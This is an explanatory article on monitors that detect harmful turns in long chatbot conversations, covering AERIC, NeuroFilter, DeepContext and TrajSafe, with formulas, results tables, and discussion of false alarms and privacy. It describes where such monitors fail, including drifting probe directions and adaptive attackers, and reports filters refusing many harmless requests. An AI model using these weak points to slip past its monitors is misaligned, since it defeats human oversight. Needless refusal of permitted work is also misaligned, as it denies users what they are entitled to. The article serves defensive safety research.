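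OpenAI reports that these updates improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others, but it doesn't give the starting rates. The 95% rate from the October tests couldn't have risen by 50%, so the 2026 tests must have been harder or measured something else.

Anthropic also tests its models on long conversations about suicide and self-harm. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios and Sonnet 4.5 in 78%, compared with 56% for the earlier Opus 4.1.

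Anthropic has also changed its misuse filters, which used to examine the model's outputs in isolation. The filters in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) judge each response in the context of the whole conversation. A probe on Claude's activations, which uses little compute, first screens all traffic. According to Anthropic, only suspicious exchanges go to a more powerful classifier, and this keeps the extra computing to about 1%.

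### A warning a few words ahead

These filters assess what the user and the model have already written. *AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor designed to detect harmful content shortly before the model writes it. For each token of a reply, the monitor takes the chat model's hidden state (Qwen3-8B or a small Gemma 4), compresses it to 128 numbers and calculates three linear scores.

The first is a hazard score. The researchers trained it on replies with labels that mark the token *o* where the harmful part begins. At token *t*, the correct output is

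$$z_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } 0\le o-t\le H\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The horizon *H* is 16 tokens, or roughly a dozen words. If the harmful part begins at token 40, the labels are as follows:

| Token *t* | Tokens until harm begins, *o* − *t* | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 24 | 16 | 1 |
| 39 | 1 | 1 |
| 40 | 0 | 1 |
| 45 | −5 | 0 |

At token 45 the reply is already harmful, but the label is 0 because the score should detect when harm is about to begin. An ordinary filter would learn to label the same token 1.

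The second score detects support, because a good reply to someone in crisis may contain alarming words. The researchers trained it to be high for safe, supportive or calming text and low for text that is harmful or about to become harmful.

The third score measures drift relative to the prompt. It subtracts a summary of the prompt's hidden states, *p*, from the current hidden state *h*. The researchers trained it on pairs of safe and unsafe replies to the same prompt, so that the unsafe reply would score higher. For a linear score with weights *w*, the difference within a pair is

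$$w\cdot(h_{\text{unsafe}}-p)-w\cdot(h_{\text{safe}}-p)=w\cdot(h_{\text{unsafe}}-h_{\text{safe}})$$

The subtraction cancels out the prompt, so the score is fitted only to the differences between the two replies. Later, when the monitor scores a single reply, a prompt on an alarming subject doesn't raise the score by itself.

The monitor adds the hazard and drift scores, subtracts the support score (with a weight for each of the last two), and smooths the result:

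$$m_t=0.3\,g_t+0.7\,m_{t-1}$$

Here *g* is the combined score for the current token. If *g* jumps from 0 to 2 and stays there, the smoothed score *m* rises to 0.60, 1.02, 1.31 and 1.52 over four tokens. The alarm threshold for Qwen was about 1.39, so the alarm would go off at the fourth token. Smoothing prevents alarms caused by a single odd token but uses up a few of the 16 tokens of warning.

To test early detection, the researchers used two sets of harmful requests and instructed the models to answer without refusing. The table compares how often the monitor and the best of three text filters raised an alarm.

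| Model and test | AERIC, within 8 tokens | AERIC, within 64 tokens | Best text filter, within 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, HarmBench | 57.5% | 64.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 34.4% | 46.6% | 37.5% |
| Qwen, SocialHarmBench | 63.5% | 68.5% | 20.4% |
| Gemma, SocialHarmBench | 67.6% | 73.6% | 33.2% |

The researchers set the threshold so that at most 10% of safe replies would raise an alarm, but they checked this only on data like the training data. The two test sets contain no harmless requests, so the false-alarm rate on them is unknown. The text filters used their own standard thresholds. If those were harder to reach, part of AERIC's advantage comes from raising alarms more readily.

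Most of AERIC's alarms came within the first eight tokens of the reply. At that point, the hidden states contain a lot of information about the request, so the monitor may only have detected that the request was harmful. That would still be useful, but it is different from predicting that a harmless-looking reply is about to become harmful.

The paper doesn't report how far ahead of the harmful part the alarms came. Stopping at the alarm would have withheld 24 to 42 tokens per reply on average, but this count includes everything after the harm began. By design, the alarm comes at most 16 tokens ahead, so it applies to the current reply, not a later turn.

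The researchers also tested AERIC on replies whose harm depends on context. With Qwen, its AUROC was 0.714 on unsafe dialogue and 0.858 on harmful advice, compared with 0.683 and 0.822 for the best streaming text filter. These figures use the score at the end of each reply, so they measure how well AERIC detects harm in finished text. On harmful advice, the hazard score alone reached 0.687, and adding the support score raised this to 0.843. This fits the labels, which train the hazard score to fall once the harm has begun and the support score to stay low.

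### Following a conversation across turns

To detect a risk that builds up over several messages, a monitor needs some record of the earlier ones. *NEUROFILTER* (Das and Fioretto, 2026) takes this record from the model's hidden states. In its main test, an assistant with access to a patient's records talks to someone from an insurance company. The assistant is allowed to discuss the current claim but not the patient's other medical history.

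After each user message, NeuroFilter compares the model's hidden state $a_t$ with the one from the turn before. It measures how far the change points in a direction *w*, which a probe learned from the changes in harmful and harmless conversations, and adds up the results:

$$C_t=\sum_{k=1}^{t}(a_k-a_{k-1})\cdot w=(a_t-a_0)\cdot w$$

NeuroFilter adds up the changes in the hidden state's position along *w*, so the intermediate positions cancel out. If the positions are 1.0, 1.5, 2.5 and 4.0, the changes are 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, and they sum to 3.0, the last position minus the first. A conversation that moved from 1.0 to 4.0 in a single turn would get the same total, so NeuroFilter measures how far the hidden state has moved from its starting point but not how it got there.

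Das and Fioretto acknowledge this but argue that training on the changes still helps the probe find a more general direction. Their evidence is slim. NeuroFilter caught two attacks of an unfamiliar kind that a probe trained on the total displacement missed, but it raised one false alarm on familiar conversations, where the other probe raised none.

In all three main models, NeuroFilter flagged every attempt to get private information by the third turn when tested on conversations like those in its training data. In one model, it also flagged 10% of harmless conversations at the second turn. The test included only about 40 conversations, so a single mistake changes these rates by several percentage points. Detection took up to seven turns when simulated attackers used other styles.

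These counts start at the beginning of the conversation, so they don't measure how many turns remained before a leak. The labels also describe what the user is trying to get, whether or not the assistant would have revealed it. NeuroFilter therefore detects the user's current intention, which can serve as a warning but doesn't predict the assistant's reply.

Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, build the record outside the chatbot. A small text model converts each user message into a vector, and a recurrent network, which carries a memory *h* from one turn to the next, updates it:

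$$h_t=h_{t-1}+z_t\odot(c_t-h_{t-1})$$

Here $c_t$ is a proposed new memory, and $z_t$ determines how far the old memory moves towards it. The symbol ⊙ means the network does this separately for each of the memory's 2,048 numbers. If *z* is 0.2 for one of them, that number keeps 80% of its old value. The simple tracker from the restaurant competition also kept a fraction of its old belief, but this network learns from examples what to keep.

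Albrethsen and colleagues, of the AI security company Highflame, tested the system on 210 conversations in which users tried to get around a model's safeguards and 800 harmless ones. It caught 83% of the attempts, after 4.2 turns on average, and 86% of its alarms were correct. Its F1 score was 0.84, compared with 0.67 for the best of nine other filters. The harmful conversations were longer, with a median of seven turns against four, so the number of turns alone would have helped distinguish them from the harmless ones.

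Four of the other filters were language models, and none of them did better with the full transcript than with only the last five turns. Llama Guard 4's F1 score was 0.51 with the last five turns and 0.42 with the full transcript.

TrajSafe, a monitor from Guo and colleagues, is a fine-tuned language model with 3 billion parameters that reads the transcript before each reply. It usually gives no advice, but when it detects a risk, it sends the chatbot written advice, for example to ask about the user's purpose, keep the answer general or suggest a safer goal. The only information it keeps from one reply to the next is the transcript and its own earlier advice.

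TrajSafe's training reward depended on how harmful the finished conversation was and how often TrajSafe had intervened, so advice in the first turn could earn a reward for preventing harm in the fourth. TrajSafe is the only one of the four systems whose training directly rewards looking several turns ahead, though it can earn that reward without predicting the user's later messages.

The table compares it with gpt-oss-safeguard, the strongest of the existing filters at preventing harm, in the version that checks only the user's messages.

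| Chat model | Harmful help: no monitor | gpt-oss-safeguard | TrajSafe | Harmless requests refused: no monitor | gpt-oss-safeguard | TrajSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.4% | 29.6% | 9.9% | 8.9% | 55.5% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.4% | 14.4% | 0.8% | 21.2% | 62.3% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 14.4% | 6.1% | 0.8% | 12.3% | 53.4% | 15.1% |

TrajSafe had the advantage of training on other scenarios from the same benchmark. But it also reduced Llama's rate of harmful help from 73.1% to 15.4% on scenarios from an unrelated benchmark. All the users were simulated, and real people may be less predictable.

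### Model state or transcript?

The four systems differ in what they read and where they keep their record:

| System | What it reads | Where the record of earlier turns is | When it can warn |
|---|---|---|---|
| AERIC | Hidden states during the reply | In the chatbot's hidden states | Up to 16 tokens before the harmful part |
| NeuroFilter | Hidden states after each user message | In the chatbot's hidden states | Before the reply |
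| DeepContext | User messages | In a separate network's memory | Before the reply |
| TrajSafe | The whole transcript | In the transcript and its own advice | Before the reply |

None of the four papers trains a text monitor and a hidden-state monitor on the same labels, so they can't show that hidden states reveal more than a good reader would find in the transcript. This matters most for NeuroFilter, which uses Llama Guard 4 for comparison, a general-purpose filter that missed 65% of the attacks in the insurance test and flagged every harmless conversation. Simulated attackers probably use different words from ordinary insurers, so a classifier using only word counts might have done well if trained on the same conversations.

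In a closer comparison, Anthropic used synthetic data to train monitors that reuse the chatbot's own computation. The best one added about one layer's worth of computing and slightly outperformed a separate classifier that needed about a quarter as much computing as the chatbot. Anthropic cautions that attackers who adapt to the new monitor could change this result.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* also found that probes and text classifiers work particularly well together, so they must make partly different mistakes. This doesn't prove that the probe detects anything that couldn't be inferred from the text, because two text classifiers with different training might also complement each other.

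Speed is the better-supported reason to use hidden states. AERIC made replies 2.3% slower, compared with 34% for TrajSafe. A probe can check every message and pass the few that need a closer look to a more careful monitor, which can be too slow to run on all of them.

### When the readings shift

Monitors that read hidden states depend on directions keeping the same meaning throughout a conversation, but in the chakras conversation a direction for truth reversed within a few turns. AERIC sets its threshold on single replies and doesn't test whether it still works at turn 20. NeuroFilter learns from whole conversations, but it measures distance from the starting point. If harmless conversations also drift along its direction, their scores will rise as they get longer.

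The directions are also specific to a task. A probe for general harmfulness was never more than 65% accurate on the insurance conversations, and the directions for private medical details and private calendar entries were almost at right angles. Many of NeuroFilter's probes became less accurate after the chatbot was trained further, so Das and Fioretto recommend retraining the probes each time.

DeepContext and TrajSafe avoid this problem because they read only text. The same TrajSafe monitor worked with three chatbots, including GPT-5-mini, whose hidden states outsiders can't access.

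### False alarms and privacy

Serious risks are rare, so even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. DeepContext's published scores imply that it flagged about 28 of the 800 harmless conversations, or 3.5%. If one conversation in a thousand were harmful, DeepContext would catch 83 of the 100 harmful ones in every 100,000 and raise about 3,500 false alarms.

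Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If a monitor wrongly flagged 10% of safe replies, which is AERIC's limit, and its mistakes were independent, 88% of harmless 20-reply conversations would contain at least one false alarm. The monitor may score ordinary conversations as much safer than its calibration data, but someone would have to measure that. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that one system, in which lightweight classifiers pass suspicious exchanges to classifiers that use more compute, refused only 0.036% of real traffic, or about one request in 2,800.

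The harm from a false alarm depends on the response it triggers. A clarifying question takes the user a few seconds to answer, and unnecessary activation capping might only make the reply sound more formal. Alerting a friend unnecessarily could do more harm. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that may notify a person the user has chosen, but only after both automated systems and trained reviewers have detected a serious concern.

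The human check reduces mistakes, but someone at the company may then read a very private conversation. In 2025, OpenAI was having human reviewers read conversations about plans to harm others, and the reviewers could refer imminent threats to the police. OpenAI wasn't referring self-harm cases to the police, citing users' privacy.

To follow a risk across conversations, the company must also keep some information about the earlier ones. OpenAI has previewed a system for business customers who don't allow it to store their data. The system analyses conversations without giving staff access to them, discards the content and keeps only narrowly defined signals of abuse.

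Storing hidden states instead of text wouldn't solve the privacy problem. NeuroFilter needs only about 40 kilobytes for its probe and the previous hidden state, but natural language autoencoders have recovered traits such as a user's gender or occupation from a single hidden state. A company that deleted a transcript but kept the hidden states could still hold personal information about the user.
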